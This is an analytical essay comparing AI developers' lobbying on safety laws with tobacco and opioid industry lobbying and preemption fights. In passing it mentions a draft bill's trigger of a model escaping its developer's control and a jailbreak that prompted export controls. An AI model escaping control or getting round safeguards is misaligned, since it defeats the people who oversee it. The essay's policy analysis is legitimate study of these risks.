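In a 2005 article, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco, studied Philip Morris's internal papers. They found that the company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale, and that it hoped regulation would help with all three and improve its position in court. According to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), the company worked closely with legislators and ran polls that offered people two extremes, so that its own position looked popular. It also planned to divide public health groups and set itself apart from other cigarette makers.

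One of Philip Morris's own surveys found that 63 per cent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Malone took this as a reason for caution about any bill the company could accept. If the survey was right, Philip Morris stood to gain from FDA regulation even if the rules were strict.

In 2004 legislators introduced identical bills in the House and Senate, with the support of both Philip Morris and major health groups. The House rejected the proposal that year, and supporters brought it back in 2005. It passed in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

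R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the largest cigarette companies after Philip Morris, called the 2009 Tobacco Control Act the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, most of them Marlboros. Limits on advertising hurt a well-known brand less than a brand trying to win its customers. The Act also let cigarettes that were on sale by 15 February 2007 stay on the market without FDA approval, which most newer products would need. In August 2009 Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued over the marketing restrictions, but Philip Morris did not join them.

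The Act let the FDA set standards for what went into cigarettes, order companies to reduce nicotine and restrict marketing. It banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate, called for large pictorial warnings and restored the power to regulate tobacco advertising that Congress had taken from states and cities in the 1960s. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes, require a prescription for them or reduce their nicotine to zero. The flavour ban left out menthol, which was in about 70 per cent of the cigarettes that African Americans smoked. States could no longer set their own standards for the product, except on fire safety. Before setting a standard, the FDA had to consider whether it was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. Glantz and his co-authors expected each requirement to lead to years of lawsuits.

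#### The case for the bargain and the case against

Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids thought a compromise with Philip Morris was the only way to get any federal authority over tobacco. They had negotiated the basic terms when Republicans controlled Congress and looked likely to keep it. Givel (2005) records their argument that the bill would "protect kids and save lives" by limiting advertising, disclosing dangers and making the products less harmful. A regulator can also start using limited powers immediately, and Congress can add to them later.

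Critics responded by citing earlier deals with the tobacco industry. In 1965 Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets and, in return, barred state and local governments from regulating cigarette advertising. The companies could also now defend themselves in court by arguing that smokers had read the warning. Around 1970 health advocates worked with the companies to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. This also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run in reply, which had affected smokers more than the advertisements did. The companies then advertised elsewhere. Glantz and colleagues contrast these deals with the law that made airline flights smoke-free, which Congress passed despite the industry's fierce opposition.

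They also thought the health groups had misjudged the political situation. By 2009 the Democrats held Congress and the White House, and an appeals court had just upheld Kessler's fraud ruling, yet the bill gave the industry three non-voting seats on the committee advising the FDA. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* argued that the company's campaign was already splitting the anti-smoking movement, as the company had planned since a 1996 exercise called Project Sunrise. The split was real, but disagreement over the compromise could have caused it without the company's involvement.

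Both sides can find support in the record since 2009. The share of high school students who smoke cigarettes fell from about 17 per cent in 2009 to under 2 per cent in 2024. But smoking was already falling, Congress sharply raised the cigarette tax in 2009, and many teenagers turned to e-cigarettes, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from the Act. The FDA's strongest powers have hardly changed the cigarette itself. The agency proposed a menthol ban in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The FDA first proposed a rule to cut nicotine to barely addictive levels that same month, more than fifteen years after Congress allowed it to. Lawsuits kept the pictorial warnings off packets for at least as long.

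Philip Morris did not gain the monopoly its rivals had feared. Its share of the American cigarette market was about 46 per cent in 2024, slightly lower than when the Act passed. The company mainly got what Berlind had asked for, a system in which adults may continue to buy cigarettes.

### Why a market leader may want regulation

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even when its own costs rise too. Regulation can have this effect because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, auditors and paperwork whether it has a thousand customers or a million.

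Suppose two AI developers both have a profit margin of 8 percent. Large makes $800 million on yearly sales of $10 billion, and Small makes $16 million on sales of $200 million. A new law then costs each of them $20 million a year. Large's profit falls by 2.5 percent to $780 million, while Small now loses $4 million a year. If Small closes and half its business goes to Large, Large gains $100 million in yearly sales. Suppose Large keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit, since it has already paid for its offices and compliance staff. Its profit would then rise by $30 million to $810 million, which is $10 million more than before the law.

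The result depends on Small having to pay. If the law exempts companies with sales below $500 million, Small keeps its $16 million and Large is simply $20 million poorer. The exemption would not help every company, since a third with sales of $600 million and the same profit rate would lose more than two fifths of its profit. But anyone who suspects a company of using safety law against small competitors should first check whether the law covers those competitors.

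Philip Morris had two other reasons that did not depend on rivals. A company facing lawsuits may want a federal standard so that it can tell juries it obeyed the rules, and a company that people distrust may want a government agency to vouch for it. OpenAI has openly given a version of the second reason. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that leading in technology would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it, and he described strong safeguards as part of what widespread adoption requires. Wanting customers to trust a product is reasonable, provided the safeguards work.

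A law also isn't bad just because some of its supporters are self-interested. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they sold liquor illegally. Whether such a law was good depended on how it affected drinking, but the bootleggers' support was still a good reason to read its details.

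### What AI developers said and what they asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should consider licensing the most capable AI models. A month later Time reported, citing documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had been lobbying to soften the European Union's AI Act. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, an early general-purpose model, was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by nature, and placed lighter duties on them.

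OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views. Its argument was reasonable, since the same model can write a birthday poem or sort job applicants. But it would have left more of the duty with the companies that build products on a model and less with the company that trains it. At the time, Altman was calling for oversight of future models, while his company was objecting to a category that would have covered the models it sold.

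California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill might drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic asked for changes. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes its proposal for "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", under which companies would be held responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of having to follow prescribed precautions. Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's changes, and Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

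Deterrence works poorly when a disaster could bankrupt the company responsible or do even greater harm. By 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing before release, a rule similar to what his company had tried to remove from SB 1047. His stated reason is that the models had become more dangerous, and this may be why he changed his mind.

Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, writing that its requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and welcomed the exemptions for smaller firms. Such a law requires little change at first from a company that already follows these practices, but it makes it harder for that company to stop publishing when a competitor does. OpenAI did not endorse the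 bill while legislators were debating it. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's code of practice.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that a company might face penalties before it could correct a faulty safety plan. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that was closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support for it and asked for a federal law.

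On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent assessors of AI risk, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require companies that synthesise genes to screen for dangerous orders. Lehane said, "Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past," and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say which bills he meant or explain the earlier objections. The endorsements came after all four bills had passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature.

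In the same post he listed SB 53 and RAISE among the laws OpenAI "has supported", along with independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. This is hard to reconcile with the company's letter of August 2025, or with Bores's accusation that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat audits in Massachusetts. A company can truthfully say it supports audits in principle and still lobby over who conducts them, how often, and what happens to a developer that fails. Outsiders would need to see OpenAI's proposed amendments to know whether it had tried to weaken the audits.

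The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft from June that *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" but did not name this bill. Anthropic sent congressional offices its own text.

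| Law or bill | Company | What it said in public | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | OpenAI | Governments should regulate powerful AI, perhaps with licences | Do not class general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves |
| SB 1047 (California), 2024 | OpenAI | Washington should handle these risks | Rejection of the bill |
| SB 1047 (California), 2024 | Anthropic | Benefits probably outweigh costs, once amended | Penalties after a catastrophe instead of required precautions |
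| SB 53 (California), 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed it before passage | A law close to its existing practice, with smaller firms exempt |
| SB 53 (California), 2025 | OpenAI | Later listed it as a law it had supported | Credit for federal or European agreements in place of state rules |
| RAISE Act (New York), 2025 | Anthropic | Voiced concerns, then welcomed the signed law | Clearer definitions and a chance to fix faults before penalties |
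| RAISE Act (New York), 2025 | OpenAI | Supported the signed law | A single federal standard |
| Four California bills, 2026 | OpenAI | Endorsed all four, some for the first time | The governor's signature |
| Federal law, 2026 | OpenAI | Congress should act before it adjourns | Rules for a handful of leading developers, sparing startups and open models |
| Federal law, 2026 | Anthropic | Government should be able to block dangerous models | Its own draft, with a court deciding whether to block |

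The companies have become more supportive of regulation since 2023. OpenAI's position has changed more than Anthropic's because it was less supportive to begin with. They have been most willing to back bills that others had already passed or softened. Philip Morris did more than this for the Tobacco Control Act, which it worked on for nine years. That is a slight reason not to treat a company's effort for a law as a sign of good faith.

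### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", including government power to block dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that at the time the company was preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court, and Congress was negotiating over whether to override state AI laws.

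On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text last edited on 29 September. The findings section was empty, the penalties were blank, and the drafters were still choosing between several titles.

The draft covered any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. It also set a revenue test of $500 million. Its main duties fell on the biggest developers, which would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days. The Department of Commerce would be the regulator.

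#### Evaluators, the court and the states

The evaluators would register with Commerce. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

To block the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court in Washington and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the court agreed, it could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

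States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, but would keep their laws on child safety, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

#### The critics' objections

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) made the fullest case against the draft. It compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which also requires outside evaluators but sets licensing requirements for them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Credit rating agencies faced the same temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

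The court procedure drew the angriest response. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require them to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. He thought the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to get than under existing law, partly because it also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

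Hashim also objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules. The Tobacco Control Act was stronger on this point because it let the FDA write new standards as evidence changed, although the FDA was slow to do so. Tobacco companies also paid their fees to the agency instead of to inspectors they chose. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

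#### The company's defence

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that his team had shared a draft with a small number of offices. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers could shut a model down. He added that the draft preserved the right to sue under state common law, so Anthropic had not asked for the protection from lawsuits that Philip Morris hoped to get from regulation.

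Cimino wanted a court that could act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but he thought this power "should be guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz replied that in workplace safety cases a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted AI cases to work the same way, with the government taking the model down first and the developer arguing afterwards. Cimino also said that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to revisit them.

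Anthropic had a recent reason to want judges involved, because export controls had forced it to suspend two models that summer. Masnick (2026), of the blog Techdirt, reports that the controls were prompted by a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had tipped off the government. The Pentagon had separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for limits on military use of Claude. An official who can suspend a product without giving reasons can also threaten to do so to punish its maker. Mowshowitz took the risk of abuse seriously but thought a formal procedure with a quick appeal would address it, and concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests first.

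The fear of arbitrary government explains why the draft included a court, but not why evaluators could certify themselves or why Commerce could not write standards. Those choices made the law cheaper and more predictable for the companies under it. They are also hard to reconcile with Cimino's statement that Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes "a very strong federal standard", since the bill already before Congress was stricter about evaluators.

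#### Amodei's reply

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to govern the pace of development. The last three go well beyond anything Cimino claimed for the October draft. Anthropic had already voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, who had access like that of employees.

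On 7 December Anthropic's CEO addressed the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read it. He said some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone too far by writing a complete document with overly broad preemption wording. He said the company's position had not changed, pointed to his work on a substitute for SB 1047 and his support for tighter state laws, and promised to join the lobbying himself in the coming months.

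If Anthropic's chief executive had not read the text, it is poor evidence of what he believes. But legislators receive a company's proposals from its lobbyists, and Anthropic's had spent weeks offering Congress a weaker law than the one he was describing in public. The tobacco archive shows that Philip Morris planned such a gap between its public statements and its lobbying. No public evidence shows that Anthropic did, and its explanation that a team overstepped is plausible. The next text Anthropic sends to Congress will be a fairer test than either man's account of the last one.

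### The charge that safety is the strategy

Hashim and Calvin accuse Anthropic of asking for too little regulation, while David Sacks accuses it of asking for too much. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that it was to blame for a rush of state laws that was hurting startups. He has since argued that safeguards for advanced systems could be a greater burden for smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes. LeCun had made much the same accusation in defense of open models.

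The charge makes economic sense, as the example of Large and Small shows, but it doesn't fit the laws well. Amodei replied at the time that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The leaked draft had a $500 million threshold too. Anthropic also opposed the federal attempt to freeze state AI laws, although a company trying to shut out competitors might still prefer many laws to none. In October, it circulated a bill less demanding than the one already in Congress, which would be an odd choice if it wanted to raise its rivals' compliance costs.

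Sacks had interests of his own, as an investor in technology companies and as an official of an administration that wanted fewer AI rules. Reynolds and Lorillard also had their own interests when they attacked the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", but their complaint about advertising limits was partly right. The leading tobacco company wanted that law and the next two fought it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have ended up supporting many of the same state laws, so neither is obviously using them against the other.

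The charge is more convincing about open-weight models, the kind LeCun was defending. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter defending them against possible federal limits. According to Masnick, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all missing at first, but OpenAI and Google signed within days once people noticed. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. It said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the restrictions it favoured would remove most of what makes open models useful.

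A revenue exemption does not solve this problem, because the burden depends on how a company releases its model rather than on its revenue. If a law requires every developer to be able to shut its model down, Anthropic can comply by switching off its servers. A company that has published its model's weights cannot comply, since copies are already running on other people's machines. Such a rule would hurt some of Anthropic's strongest competitors and have little effect on Anthropic. There is also a serious safety argument for it, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once strangers have copied it.

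## Lobbying through allied groups and overriding state laws

An allied group is an organisation that argues for an industry's position while appearing to speak for others. Philip Morris asked Congress for the 2009 tobacco law under its own name, but opioid companies often had help from patients, doctors and cancer charities, whom legislators would rather hear from. Opioid makers and dozens of allied groups met in Washington for more than a decade, and the public knew little about it until reporters obtained some of their documents.

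### The Pain Care Forum

Burt Rosen, Purdue's Washington lobbyist, co-founded the Pain Care Forum, which first met in February 2005 and had no office or website. Drug companies, trade groups and dozens of industry-funded non-profits took part, and senior White House and FDA officials came to its monthly meetings as guests. Purdue said the forum was like hundreds of other policy coalitions. In 2016, the Associated Press and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reconstructed the forum's work from hundreds of documents, including some that Chicago held because it was suing drugmakers.

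According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pro-painkiller echo chamber shaped policy amid drug epidemic*, the forum's participants spent more than $740 million on lobbying and gave more than $140 million to political campaigns between 2006 and 2015. Groups that wanted tighter limits on painkillers spent about $4 million, less than a two-hundredth of that total. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance over opioids, because drug companies also lobby about patents, prices and insurance, and nobody can separate out the share spent on painkillers. But the companies and their allies employed an average of 1,350 lobbyists a year in the state capitals, where their opponents had about eight.

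The forum's members got other people to make their case. They drafted a bill calling for a national study of pain, and Congress included parts of it in the 2010 health care law. The Institute of Medicine published the study in 2011, estimating that more than 100 million Americans had chronic pain. Nearly half of the experts who wrote it had held leading positions in groups connected to the forum. Purdue then gave one of those groups, the American Pain Foundation, $150,000 to promote the findings. By 2014 Margaret Hamburg, who ran the FDA, was citing the 100 million figure in speeches as a reason to keep painkillers available. Michael Von Korff, whose research contributed to the estimate and who belonged to a group that wanted tighter prescribing, said the figure mostly described people with ordinary pain who were already managing fairly well. The institute's parent body stood by the report.

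The forum also campaigned against restrictions the FDA was considering. In 2009 the agency suggested requiring doctors to train before prescribing long-acting opioids and tracking the prescriptions in electronic registries. The forum helped produce more than 2,000 public comments against new barriers and a 4,000-signature petition against registries. The FDA retreated to optional classes paid for by drugmakers. Its outside advisers voted 25 to 10 against this plan because they thought it would do little about abuse, but the agency adopted it anyway, a month after briefing the forum. Officials said that compulsory certification would have burdened doctors and disrupted care. Many doctors did complain about paperwork, so the FDA may already have been partly inclined to drop the requirements when the forum campaigned against them.

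### Who paid the patient groups

The American Pain Foundation got nearly 90 per cent of its money from industry, and it closed in 2012 after Senate investigators asked about that funding. The Cancer Action Network, the lobbying arm of the American Cancer Society, said only 6 per cent of its funding came from drug companies. The Academy of Integrative Pain Management said 15 per cent of its funding did, although drugmakers and their allies paid for all of its state lobbying.

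In 2014 these two groups opposed a Tennessee bill to repeal a law that made it hard to discipline doctors for overprescribing. The year before, more than 900 babies in the state had been born addicted to drugs, many of them to opioids prescribed to their mothers. The bill would still have let doctors treat cancer patients with opioids, and its sponsor, Ryan Williams, was shocked that a cancer charity opposed it. The network said it feared that cancer patients would lose access to their medicine. The bill failed that year but passed both houses unanimously the next. In Massachusetts, legislators told the Center for Public Integrity that no drug lobbyist had approached them about limits on prescribing. They had instead heard from a woman with long-term back pain, who worked with groups partly funded by drug companies and brought other patients to meet the legislators.

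In a later Senate inquiry, Claire McCaskill, a Democrat from Missouri, asked the makers of the five best-selling opioid painkillers for their records. The companies had given more than $10 million to 14 advocacy groups and affiliated doctors between 2012 and 2017, according to The Evening Sun's *Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic* (2018). This was a small part of the industry's political spending, and McCaskill's report left out some of the largest and most politically active manufacturers.

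Several of the companies replied that they had set no conditions on the money and had not made anyone campaign for their products. This could well be true, since a company can pay to spread the views of a group that already agrees with it, without having to change the group's mind. Bob Twillman, who ran the Academy of Integrative Pain Management, said, "We don't always do the things they want us to do," citing his support for reasonable limits on prescribing.

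### The law that narrowed the drug agency's power

Patient groups also sided with the wholesalers that ship opioids to pharmacies. American law requires wholesalers to report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The agency can move to revoke the licence of a company that fails to report them, after giving it at least 30 days to explain itself. In the worst cases it can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops all the company's shipments of controlled drugs. To issue one, it had to show an "imminent danger" to the public, a phrase Congress had never defined.

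From 2007 the DEA brought a series of cases against the big drug wholesalers. Joseph Rannazzisi, the official who later accused them of knowingly supplying bad pharmacies, ran the campaign, and Linden Barber, a DEA lawyer, designed its legal strategy. Barber left in 2011 to represent drug companies. In February 2014 Tom Marino, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to define "imminent danger" narrowly. *The drug industry's triumph over the DEA* (Higham and Bernstein, 2017), an investigation for the *Washington Post* and *60 Minutes*, reported a June 2014 email in which a Justice Department official told a colleague that Barber "wrote the Marino bill".

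Barber (2015) testified before a House subcommittee in January 2015 in favor of a later version of the bill. He introduced himself as a law firm partner and former DEA lawyer, and spoke about keeping drugs off the black market while "ensuring access to these helpful medications" for patients who needed them. Two and a half years later he went to work for Cardinal Health, one of the wholesalers he had once pursued.

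The wholesalers' trade association had wanted the law for years, and the trade journal Pharmaceutical Commerce called its passage "a feather in the cap" for the group. Political committees representing the drug industry gave at least $1.5 million to the 23 members of Congress who sponsored versions of it. Patient groups sent legislators a letter of support. The Intercept's *Opioid Lobbyist Left a Digital Fingerprint on a Campaign by “Patient Advocates”* (2017) reported that the letter's file data listed Kristen Freitas, a lobbyist for the wholesalers' association, as its creator. File data cannot show who wrote each sentence, and the patient groups may have agreed with the whole letter. But legislators who read it would have had no reason to think it came from the wholesalers.

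Both houses passed the final bill without a recorded objection, and President Obama signed it on 19 April 2016. The *Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016* requires the DEA to show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious injury or drug abuse before it can immediately suspend a company. The Act also lets a company facing the slower procedure submit a plan to correct its faults, but this step does not apply to immediate suspensions.

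People still dispute who wanted this wording. The office of Orrin Hatch, the senator who negotiated it, said the DEA had proposed it. Grassley (2017), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also said the agency had helped write the bill. According to a Justice Department email from November 2015, the DEA thought the wording "wasn't a great solution" but was the best available. By then Rannazzisi had retired. Marino and another sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, had asked for an investigation into whether he had tried to intimidate Congress, but it led to no action against him. The DEA's new head wanted better relations with the industry.

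#### Did it make a difference?

John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, thought the new standard made it "all but logically impossible" to suspend a company for breaking the law. He and Katherine Legel, a former DEA law clerk, wrote in an article quoted by Marquette University Law School that if Congress had meant to end the DEA's power to suspend companies, it could hardly have designed a better way. The wholesalers' association denied that the law reduced enforcement.

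Both sides could cite the DEA's testimony. In December 2017 Demetra Ashley, who then ran Rannazzisi's old division, told senators that the law had made urgent cases harder and that Congress should revise it, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *DEA official says 2016 law that undermined enforcement should be changed* (2017). At the same hearing she said, "It does not stop us from doing our job," The Washington Times (2017) reported. Ashley (2017), in *Statement of Demetra Ashley*, added that immediate suspensions had made up less than 3 per cent of the registrations the agency revoked each year. That figure is a poor measure of how useful the power was against wholesalers, because it counts a single doctor the same as a warehouse that supplies a thousand pharmacies.

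Suspensions fell before the law passed, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the law. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA had issued 59 immediate suspension orders in the 2011 financial year and 5 in 2015, the year before the law passed. It issued 10 in 2016 and 6 in 2017. Officials told the inspector general that suspensions fell because a judge had criticised the agency for thin evidence in a case against Cardinal, a large operation against Florida clinics had ended, and the DEA's lawyers and investigators got on badly.

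Jonathan Novak, a former DEA lawyer, suspected another reason for the weaker enforcement. At least 56 DEA and Justice Department officials had gone to work for drug companies or their law firms since 2000. Novak said his colleagues feared facing the best of these former officials in court, and that some colleagues were "auditioning for the industry." If he was right, the industry's influence had weakened enforcement before the law made the change harder to reverse. None of this was the kind of fraud Purdue pleaded guilty to, and hiring former officials is legal.

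In October 2017, McCaskill introduced a bill to repeal the law (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *McCaskill Announces Legislation Repealing 2016 Law*), but Congress did not pass it. In May 2018, the DEA suspended Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana wholesaler, then withdrew the order after a federal judge temporarily blocked it.

#### The patients' case

The U.S. Pain Foundation and 31 other groups asked Congress to keep the law, arguing that it stopped the DEA from restricting the supply of pain medicine without transparency or due process. The foundation had received more money from opioid makers than any other group in McCaskill's inquiry. Chambers (2017), who led an association for people with fibromyalgia and chronic pain, told senators that untreated pain and addiction were two parts of the same problem, and that the opioid crisis had begun long before April 2016.

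The patients had good reason to worry. In 2012 the DEA suspended a Walgreens warehouse in Florida that supplied nearly a thousand pharmacies, because a few of them were selling enormous numbers of pills. In 2019 the FDA warned that some patients had suffered severe withdrawal, and some had killed themselves, after doctors took them off opioids too abruptly. The legal complaint had some merit too, since appeal judges had also questioned the vagueness of "imminent danger".

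Jennifer Weiss-Burke had no such backing when she asked New Mexico's legislature in 2012 to limit first opioid prescriptions for short-term pain to seven days. Her teenage son had become addicted after a hospital gave him an opioid for a broken collarbone, and he died of a heroin overdose in 2011. The bill exempted people with chronic pain. Members of the Pain Care Forum had 15 lobbyists in the state that year, up from nine, and the bill died in committee. Both she and the pain patients were describing real suffering, but drug companies paid to bring the patients' side to legislators' attention, while most of the groups on her side were small organisations that bereaved families had started.

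### Floors and ceilings

Weiss-Burke went to her state capital because Washington had done little. Preemption can take that option away. A higher level of government can set a floor, which lets lower levels pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and about 30 states require employers to pay more. Whether a law sets a floor or a ceiling depends on its wording, and one law can do both. The 2009 tobacco law set a ceiling on rules about what goes into a cigarette, but states and cities can still restrict sales more strictly than the federal government does.

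A federal limit on how strict state laws can be may still benefit the public if Congress also passes a strong national standard, because that standard protects people in states that would never have acted. The limit can harm the public if the national standard is weak or if Congress sets none.

#### Smoking bans

In the 1970s, American cities began to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces, and tobacco companies had trouble stopping them. City councillors lived near the people who wanted the bans, and the industry could not send lobbyists to thousands of councils at once. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995 that the industry "could never win at the local level". The industry therefore tried to move the decision to state legislatures, where it had money and allies.

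Tobacco industry lobbyists could support a mild state law if it stopped cities from passing stronger ones. Florida's Clean Indoor Air Act of 1985, for example, restricted smoking in some public places but allowed restaurants to keep smoking sections and barred local smoking ordinances. A legislator could vote for such a law and truthfully tell constituents that it restricted smoking.

In 1994 Philip Morris and other companies tried the same thing in California by paying for a ballot measure, Proposition 188, that would have replaced strict local ordinances and a new state law with weaker statewide rules. The campaign ran under the name Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Health groups publicised who was paying for it, and about 71 per cent of voters rejected the measure. The strategy lasted longer in other states. The CDC counted 19 that still blocked some local smoking rules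 at the end of 2004, and 12 at the end of 2009.

#### Soda taxes

In 2018, the drinks industry sought a ban on new local soda taxes in California without offering any standard in return. Four cities, beginning with Berkeley, had taxed sugary drinks, and others were considering it. Drinks companies spent about $7 million putting a measure on the November ballot that would have required a two-thirds vote for any local tax increase. City governments feared losing money that paid for police, firefighters and libraries. The companies offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed the soda tax ban.

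Legislators passed the ban on 28 June, the last day for withdrawing a measure, and the companies withdrew theirs. The ban runs until the end of 2030 and leaves existing taxes in place. Scott Wiener, a state senator who later wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 on AI safety, likened the industry's tactics to aiming a nuclear weapon at the state government. In 2023 an appeals court struck down the penalty for cities that broke the ban, and voters in Santa Cruz approved a soda tax the following year.

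### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state AI laws. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, had asked Congress to reject the moratorium.

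In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Blackburn, by then a senator, negotiated a shorter moratorium with him that exempted some laws on child safety and on copying people's voices. She then decided that it still protected technology companies too much and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Ten years earlier, she had co-sponsored the opioid wholesalers' bill, which the House passed without objection. This time she had a strong local reason to oppose a federal limit on state laws, because Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of singers.

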